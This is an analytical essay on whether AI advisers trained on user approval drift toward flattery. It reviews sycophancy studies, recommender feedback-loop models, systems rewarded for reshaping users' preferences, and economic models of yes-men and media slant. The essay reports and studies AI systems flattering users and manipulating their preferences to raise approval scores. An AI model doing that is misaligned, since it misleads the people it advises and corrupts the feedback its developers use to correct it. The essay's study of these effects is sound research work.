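# Feedback Loops Between Personalised AI Advice and User Preferences, and Whether Advisers Drift Toward Flattery

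## The argument that an adviser rewarded by approval will come to flatter

Many people now ask chatbots for advice about their work, health and relationships. The companies that build these systems train them partly on which answers people like. This may lead to what researchers call *sycophancy*, where a system agrees with, validates or praises a user even though the facts don't justify it or it isn't in the user's interests. If flattered users come to want more flattery, and the system keeps learning from them, its advice could get steadily worse.

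Suppose a woman refuses to lend her brother money, and he stops speaking to her. She asks a chatbot whether she was too harsh. It replies that she had every right to set a limit, and she taps the thumbs-up button. A week later her brother sends an angry message, and she comes back to ask the chatbot how to answer it.

Her tap and her return are both *approval signals*, meaning anything a system learns from as a sign that the user was pleased. The developer may combine them with millions of others to train the next version of the chatbot. The chatbot may also have stored a note that she values firm boundaries, which it reads before answering her new question. She has changed a little too. Last week she wondered whether she had been harsh, but after hearing that she was right, she now calls her brother's message manipulative. A reply that gave his side would please her less now than it would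 have a week ago. Her rating of the new answer will therefore partly reflect the old answer's effect on her, which completes one cycle of the feedback loop.

### Agreement and flattery

Agreement is often correct. The woman may well have been right about the loan, in which case an adviser should have agreed with her. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts as flattery only "inappropriate agreement", in which a system endorses what users assert, want or think of themselves when it should correct them, add a caveat or push back. It treats strongly challenging a valid claim as the opposite error.

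That is easy to apply to a mistake about the capital of France and much harder to apply to a family quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, use the term *social sycophancy* for affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image, and point out that it can occur even when the chatbot contradicts the user. Someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told they did what was right for them has been both contradicted and flattered. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, distinguish overly agreeable or flattering answers from a less obvious kind of sycophancy, in which the system explains a subject from the user's viewpoint without endorsing it.

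The word "flattery" can mislead because we associate it with courtiers and subordinates, and a human flatterer wants something. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, trace the machine version to training data, training objectives and design choices, with no intention behind it. They also note that it usually happens in private, without the risk of ridicule that a colleague faces when gushing over the boss in a meeting.

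### Three channels from approval to advice

Approval can affect later advice through training on the pooled choices of many people, through training on one user's own feedback, or through a stored profile that the system reads when it answers. Only the last two adapt advice to the individual.

The standard way to train on pooled choices is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same question and pick one. The developer uses many of these picks to fit a *reward model*, a program that scores new answers. In the widely used Bradley–Terry version, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead means about 73%. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from where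 it started. This process can reward flattery without anyone intending it to. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that if the people choosing tend to prefer answers that share the questioner's stance, the reward model can learn the same tendency, and training against its scores can then strengthen it.

Developers often pay trained annotators to do the choosing instead of relying on users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, replaced part of this paid annotation with feedback from real users of Meta's chatbot. They considered several approval signals, including thumbs up and down, whether the user keeps talking and whether the user returns the next day, and chose the heart emoji that users can attach to a message. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, but people who gave more hearts on their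 first day were more likely to be active in the second week. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts and gave it either a modest or a larger weight in training, while keeping the weights for helpfulness and safety fixed.

In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the modest weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the larger one by 28%. The chatbot became more cheerful and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. With the larger weight it sometimes said goodbye over and over, because users tend to leave a heart at the end of a chat. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% with the modest weight and 16% with the larger one. Relationship support was among the uses where hearts rose most. This shows that a system trained on approval gets more of it but becomes somewhat worse in other ways. However, the changes Han and colleagues describe are in tone and manner, and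 a chatbot can be cheerful without taking the user's side.

*PersonaMem-v2* (2025), which presents a dataset and a training method for personalised chatbots, states that RLHF mainly captures the preferences of a population. The woman who quarrelled with her brother contributes one rating among millions, so pooled training does not teach the chatbot about her in particular. But a general habit of agreeing can still suit each user individually, because users tend to reveal their own view in the question. If her brother described the same quarrel to the same chatbot, it could tell him that he was in the right too.

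Training on one user's feedback gives each person something closer to a private reward model. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, treat a person's taste as a weighted mixture of a few shared reward functions, so the system only has to estimate the weights, which it can do from ten of the user's responses. Human judges preferred the personalised answers to the default answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o 67% of the time. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) warns that personalised AI will learn to say what the user most wants to hear. *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization* (2026) describes the whole feedback loop as a risk of its own method and advises designers not to treat positive feedback as evidence that an answer was correct. Both warnings are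 forecasts by people who build such systems, not measurements. Practical limits also restrict this kind of training. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), training for one person takes a lot of data that developers seldom have, can fit too closely to that person's quirks, and costs far more than giving the model some text about the user.

The third channel is text about the user that is given to the model. Avi Staiman and Hong Zhou, writing on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen, explain that many systems gather saved memories, custom instructions and past chats when a request comes in and give them to the model with the question, rather than retraining on the user after each conversation. Approval affects the model here only through that text, such as a note on the kind of answer the user accepted last time. The text works at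 once, whereas pooled training takes effect only with a new version of the model. In a test with synthetic users, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. Jain and colleagues used two weeks of real conversations from 38 students and found large increases in agreement in some models but no significant change in GPT 5.1.

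### Four premises and a conclusion

The argument that advice will deteriorate has four premises:

1. Users approve more of advice that agrees with them.
2. The system learns to produce what users approve.
3. Agreeable advice changes users, so that they hold their views more firmly or want more agreement.
4. Nothing outside the loop, such as competition, bad outcomes or the developer's own checks, corrects it.

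So, the argument concludes, advice narrows over time and gets worse.

The first two premises alone do not establish the conclusion. If users have a fixed taste for agreement and the system learns that taste, the advice moves to the degree of agreement that users like best and stays there. The adviser would be flattering, and possibly bad, but it would not get worse each year. Drift, a change over time that keeps going in one direction, requires the users to change as well.

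Experiments with people and records of the choices that developers train on give different impressions of how much users favour agreement. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants who talked with a sycophantic chatbot rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In the live version, however, the other chatbot was instructed to treat the user's conduct as unjustified, so the comparison was between support and opposition, and even-handed advice might have done better than either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human choices and found that people only slightly favoured the more validating answer, often most clearly when the user's claim was valid. A preference for validation is much less of a problem when the user is right, but a system trained on these choices might still learn the cruder lesson that agreement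 is rewarded.

The evidence on whether systems learn what users approve of comes from statistical models of training, experiments on language models, and live tests like the one at Meta. Chatbots already side with users more often than other people do, which is consistent with the claim but doesn't show that approval caused it.

The claim about users changing is the hardest of the four to test because it requires people to use an adviser repeatedly. Cheng and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot left people surer that they had been right in a quarrel. This supports the part of the claim about firmer views, but it doesn't show whether people want more agreement a month later. Experiments over repeated use could test that, and field studies of social media could offer evidence by analogy. Even if people don't come to want more agreement, firmer views could feed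 the loop on their own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sorted test messages by how open the user seemed to disagreement. Without any stored profile, the 14 models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of the least open messages and 14.0% of the most open. If flattery makes people less open, they will get more of it. However, these figures compare different messages and do not track people over time.

One effective correction would be enough to refute the premise that nothing outside the loop corrects it. Developers can step in, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an overly flattering update of GPT-4o in April 2025, although Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to do so while flattery brings people back. Users may learn from bad outcomes, but slowly. If the brother never calls again, his sister cannot see what would have happened had she apologised. Competition might help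 if people chose franker advisers when they could. However, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that offering people a choice between neutral, challenging and sycophantic systems did not reduce their preference for the sycophantic one. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment on how advice alters people's choices, nevertheless found little sign that market forces or users' own selection were increasing polarisation. Users can prefer a flattering adviser without their decisions becoming more polarised. Economic models and observation of chatbots in public use also bear on this premise.

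Even if all four premises are granted, the argument needs two more steps. The first is to show, with mathematical models, that the loop keeps running in one direction and does not settle. The second is to set a standard for "worse", since an adviser that has moved toward its user's outlook may have learned something about what that user values. When this counts as a loss is a philosophical question that experiments cannot decide by themselves.

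### The comparison with social media feeds

The same feedback loop appears in recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos or products to show each user. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. The system shows some items, and the user clicks on a few. Those clicks change both the system's picture of the user and the user's own interests, which then influence what the user clicks next. The paper distinguishes a *filter bubble*, the narrowing of what the system shows, from an *echo chamber*, the strengthening of a user's existing interests or views through repeated exposure. People often confuse the two, and their definitions are not settled. *Recommendation with Generative Models* (2024) uses the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's stricter definition of an echo chamber as a social structure that actively excludes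 and discredits other voices.

In this comparison, approval shapes an adviser the way clicks and likes shape a feed tuned to *engagement*, the time and activity that users give it. Training on approval also partly derives from recommender systems, since Han and colleagues present their training on hearts as an extension of those systems' use of clicks, views and likes. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) calls the echo chambers of recommender systems the closest analogy to the entrenchment of opinion it predicts from language models, and argues that personalising the models would only replace one collective chamber with a small one for each user. Cheng and colleagues draw the lesson from social media that designers have to look beyond immediate satisfaction.

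A feed, however, can only show the woman what somebody has already posted about ungrateful brothers, even if it is closely tailored to her. A chatbot can write the case for her conduct from scratch, using her brother's name and her own phrases. Staiman and Zhou think this makes an adviser's echo chamber harder to notice, because the user helps to build it. Unlike a narrow feed, which leaves out posts, a flattering answer leaves out considerations, very often the other person's. Cheng and colleagues found that their sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other party to a quarrel at all.

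An adviser can also tell people things they had not thought of, which can counteract the effect of flattery. It might agree that the woman was entitled to refuse and still ask whether her brother knew her reasons. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the chatbot's language was measurably sycophantic, but talking to it on average brought the choices of people with opposite initial leanings closer together. It also made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer. A more sycophantic version brought their choices together less. At current levels, then, flattery reduced the benefit of the information without cancelling it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* cautions that flattery could outweigh that benefit on matters closer to a person's identity or self-regard, and a quarrel with a brother is one of those.

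## Mathematical models of recommendations that change what users want

The user's response to what the system shows determines whether the feedback loop keeps pushing the user in one direction or settles down. Researchers have modelled this mainly for recommender systems, where the response is a click. Their equations can also describe an adviser if we treat kinds of reply, such as taking the user's side, as the recommended items and the user's approval as the click.

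### How interest can run away

Jiang and colleagues represent a user's interest in an item as a number, positive for interest and negative for dislike. When the system shows the item, the user clicks with probability 1/(1 + e^−interest), so an interest of 0 means an even chance of a click and an interest of 2 means about 88%. In the version they simulate, interest usually rises by a small step after a click and falls by the same step if the user sees the item without clicking. A user who likes the item clicks more often than not, so their interest tends to grow, while a user who dislikes it tends to dislike it more.

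They then ask what happens if the system keeps showing the item forever. Interest is *weakly degenerate* if it is certain to move further from its starting point than any given limit, even if it later comes back. It is *strongly degenerate* if it also stays away, so that the distance grows without limit. The same results hold when interest is measured on a bounded scale, such as the probability of a click, where degeneracy means getting arbitrarily close to an end of the scale.

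Weak degeneracy needs only mild conditions. Interest must have some chance of rising at its next step whenever it is at or above some dividing level, and some chance of falling whenever it is at or below that level. A continuity condition keeps these chances from shrinking to nothing within any limited range. Within the range from −10 to 10, for example, there is always at least some minimum chance that interest will move away from the dividing level by at least some minimum amount. Enough of these steps in a row will carry it out of the range. Such a run may be extremely unlikely, but it will happen given unlimited time, just as endless coin tosses will eventually produce 100 heads in a row.

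This theorem therefore applies even to users whose interest nearly always drifts back towards the middle, and the move away from the middle that it guarantees could take longer than a human lifetime. We can learn little from it about what a feed or a chatbot does to people in practice.

The theorem on strong degeneracy is more informative because it adds two conditions. No single step can exceed some fixed size, and the average step must be upward by at least some fixed amount when interest is very high, and downward by at least that amount when it is very low. Interest is then certain to go to one extreme or the other and stay there. This outward push adds up with every step while the random ups and downs average out, so each time interest gets far enough out, it has a better than even chance of never coming back, and eventually it doesn't. However, the theorem assumes the outward push,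 which is the self-reinforcement that people worry about, so Jiang and colleagues do not prove that people's interests reinforce themselves.

The simplest case leaves out chance altogether:

interest(t+1) = (1 + k) × interest(t) + b

Here k is how strongly present interest feeds into future interest, and b is a constant push. Suppose k is 0.05, b is 0 and the user starts with an interest of 0.1, which gives a 52% chance of a click. Each showing multiplies interest by 1.05. After 50 showings, interest is about 1.15 and the chance of a click is 76%. After 100, interest is about 13 and the user clicks almost every time. For someone who starts at −0.1, the chance of a click falls from 48% to 24% after 50 showings.

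If k lies between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k instead. With k at −0.05 and b at 0.05, the interest of the user who started at 0.1 reaches about 0.93 after 50 showings. That user's chance of clicking is then 72%, and it never gets past 73%. At that point, the runaway user's chance of clicking differs by only four percentage points. If an experiment found that people grew keener over a few weeks, they could therefore be either kind of user, and researchers would need a longer experiment to tell which.

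### Five simulated recommenders

Jiang and colleagues simulated a user and a pool of 100 items, of which the system showed five at a time for 5,000 steps. They compared five recommenders:

- *Random* picked items by chance.
- *UCB* (upper confidence bound) favoured items it had rarely tried.
- *Thompson sampling* picked items according to random draws from its current estimates of how likely each was to get a click, and explored less than UCB.
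- *Oracle* knew the user's current interest in every item and showed the top five.
- *Optimal Oracle* knew how strongly each item reinforced itself and showed the five strongest.

Optimal Oracle changed the user's interests fastest, followed by Oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and Random. With every recommender except Random, both the items shown and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five items that reinforced themselves most.

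More accurate recommenders narrow users' interests faster. They show fewer items that the user ignores and more that the user is likely to click, and the clicks raise the user's interest in those same items. Engineers normally aim for accuracy, so their usual improvements would make this problem worse.

Mixing in some random choices is a common remedy, but when Jiang and colleagues added a little noise to Oracle's rankings, users' interests grew extreme faster. Without noise, Oracle kept showing whatever the user happened to like at the start. Some noise led it to items that reinforced the user's interest more strongly, and it then kept showing those. Only larger amounts of noise slowed the process. Even purely random recommendations don't stop it if the pool of items is fixed, because users then see every item repeatedly.

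A growing pool of items can stop the runaway, because the system can then show each item only a limited number of times. This is guaranteed to be possible only if the pool grows at least in proportion to the number of showings. If it grows more slowly, the system must show some item an unlimited number of times. In the simulations, adding five new items at every step was enough to stop the runaway with Thompson sampling, and slower growth was enough with Random and UCB. New items help only if the system shows them, and no simulated rate of growth stopped the runaway with either oracle, because both kept picking from the items that reinforced themselves most.

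This remedy may not work for advisers. A chatbot gets new questions every day and can always write new sentences, but "you were right" could count as a single item however the chatbot phrases it. The woman who quarrelled with her brother might next ask about her landlord and then her manager, and the chatbot might tell her each time that the other person was at fault.

Real users are less regular than simulated ones because they sometimes click by accident or out of boredom. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, added random noise to the user's interest and proved that it does not stop the feedback loop if the noise averages zero and the system has settled on a fixed set of items. In simulations of 2,000 steps, more noise slowed the growth of interest but did not end it, even with recommenders that never settled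 on a fixed set. This is to be expected, since noise that averages zero does not change the average direction of the user's interest.

### Users who tire of repetition

The runaway results depend on interest growing with exposure, but psychologists have found that exposure can either raise or lower liking. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments on both effects. In an experiment on *mere exposure*, the growth of liking with familiarity, each extra viewing of a picture of a made-up product raised people's rating of the product's proportions by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In another on *hedonic adaptation*, the return of enjoyment to a baseline, people's enjoyment of a song dropped by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds in and one minute in.

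Even mere exposure need not lead to a runaway. In Curmei and colleagues' formula, each showing moves the user's taste towards the item by a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. This is the linear equation with a negative k, so taste settles at the item, and a user who keeps seeing moderate content develops moderate tastes. For the drift to continue, the system would have to show something more extreme each time the user's taste caught up. Curmei and colleagues also think a model is unlikely to match real behaviour if it predicts that people end up consuming a single type of content almost all the time, which counts against taking the runaway models literally. Whether real feeds narrow what people see is a separate empirical question.

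In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, the user already tires of some items, although they don't describe it that way. They drew the size of each item's step at random from between −0.01 and 0.01, so for about half the items, a click lowers interest. For these items the average step points back towards zero and their theorem on strong degeneracy doesn't apply, yet they cite it to claim that interest in every item must go to an extreme. The recommenders still narrowed the user's interests, because they found the items in the other half. Tiring of some items is therefore not enough to protect a user from a system that can find the others.

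Khritankov and Pilkevich offer a more direct model of losing interest. At each step there is some probability that the user's interest in an item partly or wholly resets. A reset could happen because the interest has been satisfied, because something else has come up, or because the item has disappeared. They prove that average interest then has a ceiling, again assuming that the system has settled on a fixed set of items:

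average step × (1/((1 − s) × q) − 1)

In this formula, q is the chance of a reset and s is the share of interest that survives it. Their average step is 0.005. If interest resets completely with a 1% chance at each step, the ceiling is about 0.5, where the user clicks 62% of the time. With a 0.1% chance, the ceiling is about 5, where the user clicks 99% of the time. A ceiling therefore always exists if people sometimes lose interest, but it is low enough to matter only if they lose interest fairly often. In simulations, the ceiling held for all four recommenders the pair tested, including those that never settled on a fixed set.

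It isn't clear which of these patterns fits agreement from an adviser. People might tire of a chatbot's stock compliments and still like hearing that they were right. Unlike a song, an adviser can also change its wording. The end of a quarrel may work like a reset, but a belief such as "my family takes advantage of me" can outlast the quarrel. If users did tire of agreement itself, the loop would correct itself, because they would approve of agreement less and a system trained on their approval would learn to agree less.

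Recent work on recommenders gives users a more active role. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models users who vary how often they click, which changes how far their opinions drift. In the simulations of *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), users accept recommended items only some of the time and otherwise choose for themselves, so they can reach items the system would not have shown. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) models users who tire of novelty rather than repetition, which suggests that simply adding variety is not a safe remedy.

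Being active does not necessarily protect users, though. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) describes an earlier proof about *biased assimilation*, the tendency to interpret new material in favour of what one already thinks. If people react this way, a population becomes polarised over time even when everyone sees the same randomly chosen content and no recommender learns anything about them.

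### Systems that gain by changing the user

In the models described so far, the system changes users only as a side effect of showing them what they like. But changing users could also become a way for the system to score higher. Suppose a developer rewards a recommender for total clicks over a year. Some users are easier to serve than others, because their tastes are more predictable or because more content matches them. The system can then get more clicks by making other users more like them. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) gives a formal account of this possibility. The system doesn't need to understand manipulation for this to happen, since training strengthens whatever behaviour leads to a higher score.

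*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied when learning systems act on an incentive to change the data they later receive. The paper calls such a change *auto-induced distributional shift* when the algorithm's own behaviour causes it. For example, a news recommender scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by predicting better, as its developers intended, or by changing its audience so that their clicks are easier to predict.

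In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a program plays a game against its own past choices. In each round it can take an extra half point, or give it up and be one point better off in the next round. The researchers set the program to count only the current round, so it should always take the half point. Ordinary training produced this behaviour. They then added an outer layer of selection, which trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this selection, the programs often gave up the half point, even though each one still counted only the current round. The selection had favoured copies that were scoring well because they had given up the half point in earlier rounds.

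Krueger and colleagues next built a simulated news site. They designed it so that users became more interested in whatever topic the site put at the top, and came back more often if they liked it. With the outer layer of selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and shifted further from where they began. Only recommenders with more than 60% accuracy showed this extra effect. Krueger and colleagues stress that the simulation assumes interests change. They found that changing the training method can increase the shift without changing the score that the system is supposed to maximise.

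Chatbot companies also select among versions. A company that tries several versions and keeps the one that brings the most people back is doing something similar to the outer layer, even if it trained each version only on single replies. It could therefore end up with a chatbot that makes people easier to please without anyone deciding to build one.

The makeup of the simulated audience also changed. Users who liked the recommendations came back and the others gradually left, until typically only one type of user remained after a few hundred steps. An adviser's audience could shift in the same way if people who dislike flattery leave. The approval signals would then increasingly favour flattery, even if no individual user had changed their mind.

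### A penalty on changing preferences

One response is to estimate how a system will change users' preferences before releasing it, and to penalise unwanted changes during training. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, using simulated users whose tastes were points on a circle. At each step, the users' tastes shifted to better suit the content they expected to see. Users chose more predictably when their tastes were near either of two points on the circle, which gave the system an incentive to move them there.

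The team scored each recommender in three ways. The first score, ordinary engagement, measures how well the content matches users' tastes at the time. The second uses the tastes they started with. The third uses the tastes they would have developed if they had seen randomly chosen content, which is the team's stand-in for natural change. The penalised systems were trained on all three scores with equal weight, and the others on engagement alone. A short-horizon system optimises only for the next step, while a long-horizon system optimises for the total over many steps.

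| Recommender | Engagement | By starting tastes | By natural tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon system without a penalty got the most engagement, but its users gained nothing when judged by their original tastes. With the penalty they did gain, though it reduced engagement by about 30%. That is a large loss for a company that depends on engagement, although Carroll and colleagues describe it as slight. The method also worked when they had no access to users' true tastes, as real companies would not, and trained the recommender on a model of users learned from records of past choices.

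Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift preferences. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty can help where the problem exists, but not how common the problem is. The penalty is deliberately cautious and applies to any shift the designers haven't listed as safe, including those a person might welcome, such as coming to enjoy a new kind of music.

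### Why a short horizon is only a partial answer

Developers could remove part of the incentive to change users' preferences by training systems to optimise only for the next response. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories but would come to love them if he saw enough. The system loses 100 points the first time it shows him one and gains 100 points each time after that. It only breaks even over two steps, so it has an incentive to convert Bob only if it looks at least three steps ahead. The paper also proves, for a simple class of models, that if users are more rewarding on average after a change than before it, a system with a long enough horizon will always have an incentive to bring the change about.

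Other kinds of influence bring an immediate reward. Clickbait gets a click now but erodes the user's trust later, so a system that optimises over a short horizon will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. According to Carroll and Foote's team, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Flattery can work the same way, since it can win an annotator's approval within a single reply. Short-horizon training doesn't reward a chatbot for making the woman more dependent on agreement next month, but it still rewards agreeing with her today, which may change her anyway.

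Designers can also keep the long horizon but remove the incentive to change people. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) suggests rewarding a system for predicted clicks, where the prediction ignores any effect of changed opinions. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, tested this kind of approach on the simulated news site of Krueger and colleagues. They scored each recommender as though users' preferences had developed without its influence. Preferences then drifted more slowly, with little loss of accuracy, but they still drifted because users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its unintended side effects are harmless, and that this is hard to prove.

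Tying the system to the user's original preferences also has a drawback. Carroll and Foote's team imagine a therapy chatbot for a man called Charlie. Its developers learn what he approves of at the start, then train the chatbot to satisfy those preferences over many long conversations. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own. Asking him again later might not help, since by then he may sincerely want that encouragement.

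## Economic and statistical models of advisers rewarded for approval

The recommender models assume that users click on what they already like, so they don't explain why people who want good advice would reward an adviser for agreeing with them. Economists studied this question long before chatbots existed, looking at employees who report to a boss and newspapers that sell to readers.

### Employees judged by the boss's opinion

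Many firms can't measure an employee's work objectively, so they rely on a supervisor's judgement. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) shows that this gives employees a reason to tell supervisors what the supervisors already think.

Suppose a manager asks an analyst whether a new product will sell. Nobody will know for years, so she can judge his report only by comparing it with her own impression. Suppose also that success and failure are equally likely, the analyst's research gives the right answer 80% of the time, the manager's impression is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the analyst does the research and reports it honestly, he agrees with her 62% of the time, because they are both right 56% of the time and both wrong 6%. If he skips the research and guesses, he agrees with her only half the time. A bonus for agreeing with the manager therefore encourages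 him to do the research.

A bonus for matching the manager's opinion also encourages a worker to find out what she thinks. If she tells him, he can earn the bonus every time by repeating it, and the firm learns nothing from his work. Prendergast concludes that some firms will do better without incentive pay, because their employees then have less reason to be dishonest.

In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, Ewerhart and Schmitz show that firms can get both effort and honesty by using what they call an integrity contract. If they are right, yes men result from how the firm uses the supervisor's judgement, and firms can avoid them without giving up subjective evaluation.

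A person who rates a chatbot's answers is in much the same position as the manager. Raters often can't check whether advice was good, so they compare it with their own views, which users often reveal in their questions. The part of the theory about effort fits less well, since nobody has to pay a language model to work. But developers still need a score that separates good answers from bad ones, and they face a similar trade-off. Giving approval less weight may reduce both flattery and the helpfulness that the model learns from approval.

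### Customers who only want the truth

Unlike employees, newspapers have customers who can leave. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) shows that these customers can push a newspaper towards telling them what they already believe, even when they want the truth.

The reason is that people use what they know to judge their sources. If a newspaper reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion, a reader who thinks this very unlikely will sensibly conclude that the newspaper is probably unreliable. The newspaper may therefore hesitate to print the story even if it has good evidence.

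The same reasoning applies to a tenant who is 70% sure that her landlord broke the law by keeping her deposit. She asks a chatbot, which she thinks is equally likely to be an expert that always knows the law or an ordinary chatbot that is right 75% of the time. If both answer honestly, she should expect the expert to agree with her 70% of the time and the ordinary chatbot 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, agreement raises the chance that she is talking to the expert from 50% to about 54%, and disagreement lowers it to about 43%. She therefore rates the chatbot more highly when it agrees with her, even though she doesn't enjoy flattery and has reasoned correctly.

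A company with an ordinary chatbot can therefore improve its reputation by making the chatbot agree more often. It can't gain by making it agree every time, because disagreement would then be a sure sign of an expert. If the tenant never learns the truth, the two pressures balance when the ordinary chatbot agrees as often as the expert would. Gentzkow and Shapiro calculate how many of its unwelcome findings it has to reverse:

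share reversed = (2c − 1)(1 − a) / (c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a)

Here c is the customer's confidence in her view and a is the accuracy of the ordinary source. With c at 0.7 and a at 0.75, the chatbot reverses a quarter of the findings that would have disappointed her. The share is zero if she has no view beforehand, and it shrinks towards zero as the source becomes more accurate. These reversals may benefit nobody. If true experts are rare, forcing every source to be honest would increase profits without hurting customers, because customers value accurate information more.

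#### Finding out the truth later

The tenant might take her case to a tribunal. If the ruling contradicts the chatbot, she will know that the chatbot was not the expert, so false agreement is risky for the company. Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that sources report honestly once customers are likely enough to learn the truth. Below that threshold, sources distort less as customers become more likely to learn it. In the tenant's case, a chance of about 28% is enough, assuming that the company's gains are proportional to its reputation and that the company starts with no view about the law.

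Weather forecasts and sports predictions offer some support for this. When forecasters give a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. The sports editors of the *New York Times* showed no overall favouritism towards the two local football teams in their predictions between 1994 and 2000, even though many readers presumably wanted those teams to win. In both cases, readers learn the truth within days. But weather and sport differ from politics or family life in other ways, so these examples don't isolate the effect of feedback.

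The model predicts little flattery from chatbots where mistakes show up quickly. Code with a serious error usually fails soon after someone runs it. But the woman who refused to lend her brother money may never find out whether she was too harsh, so the model predicts more flattery in personal and moral advice.

#### Why competition may help less with chatbots

Competition can reduce bias in this model because rivals expose each other's mistakes. One newspaper publishes a story, the others learn the truth and report it, and each additional newspaper makes it more likely that a reader will see the correction. With enough independent newspapers, bias disappears. Bias doesn't fall at all if one company owns all the newspapers and they share a reputation, because they then back each other up. Gentzkow and Shapiro also found that American television stations treated the two main candidates in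 the 2000 presidential election more equally in more competitive markets.

These assumptions fit chatbots poorly when the question is personal. A rival chatbot will not reveal what really happened between the woman and her brother, because it too will have only her side of the story. Apps that run on the same underlying model are also more like newspapers with one owner than independent rivals.

Personalisation removes another safeguard, a mixed audience. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that a newspaper whose readers are evenly split between two leanings has to be honest in equilibrium, because a slant that impresses one half puts off the other. But a chatbot answers people separately, so it can side with both a tenant and her landlord without putting either off.

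### Customers who enjoy agreement

People may also like to hear that they are right, which is hard to distinguish from the tenant's sensible inference. Gentzkow and Shapiro discuss an experiment in which people rated studies of the death penalty as better done when the results supported their views. Many researchers attribute this to a taste for agreement, but people who use their existing beliefs to judge quality would do the same. The higher ratings that people give to sycophantic chatbots are ambiguous for the same reason. The difference matters because better feedback about the truth would correct a mistaken inference but might not help someone who enjoys agreement.

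In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) assume that readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed and that newspapers can please them without lying. For example, if unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%, one newspaper can report growing fears of a recession and quote a pessimistic economist, while another reports that the economy may soon turn around and quotes an optimist. Both reports can be accurate in every detail even though each omits the evidence for the other view.

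Their reader's satisfaction depends on four things:

satisfaction = value of news − h × slant² − t × (report − belief)² − price

The number t measures the reader's taste for agreement and h measures the reader's dislike of slanted news. The report that satisfies the reader most is a compromise between the reader's belief and the facts:

report = (t × belief + h × facts) / (t + h)

If the facts are at 0, the reader's belief is at 10, and t and h are equal, the newspaper reports 5. Without a taste for agreement, t is zero and the newspaper reports the facts.

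When all readers share the same belief, adding a second newspaper doesn't change the slant. A newspaper that moved closer to the facts would please its readers less, so both choose the same report and compete on price, which makes the news cheaper.

When readers disagree, competition can make the slant worse. Suppose their beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1. A single newspaper that wants to sell to everyone slants towards the middle. Two competing newspapers slant towards −1.5 and 1.5, which are more extreme than any reader's beliefs. Moving apart makes them less appealing to readers in the middle but also less interchangeable, so both can charge more. Their reports are a compromise between these positions and the facts, so if t and h are equal and the facts are at 0, the newspapers report −0.75 and 0.75.

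People who read both newspapers get a more accurate picture. One leaves out facts that favour the left and the other facts that favour the right, so together they contain everything. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences among readers improve accuracy more than competition does, at least for people willing to read both sides.

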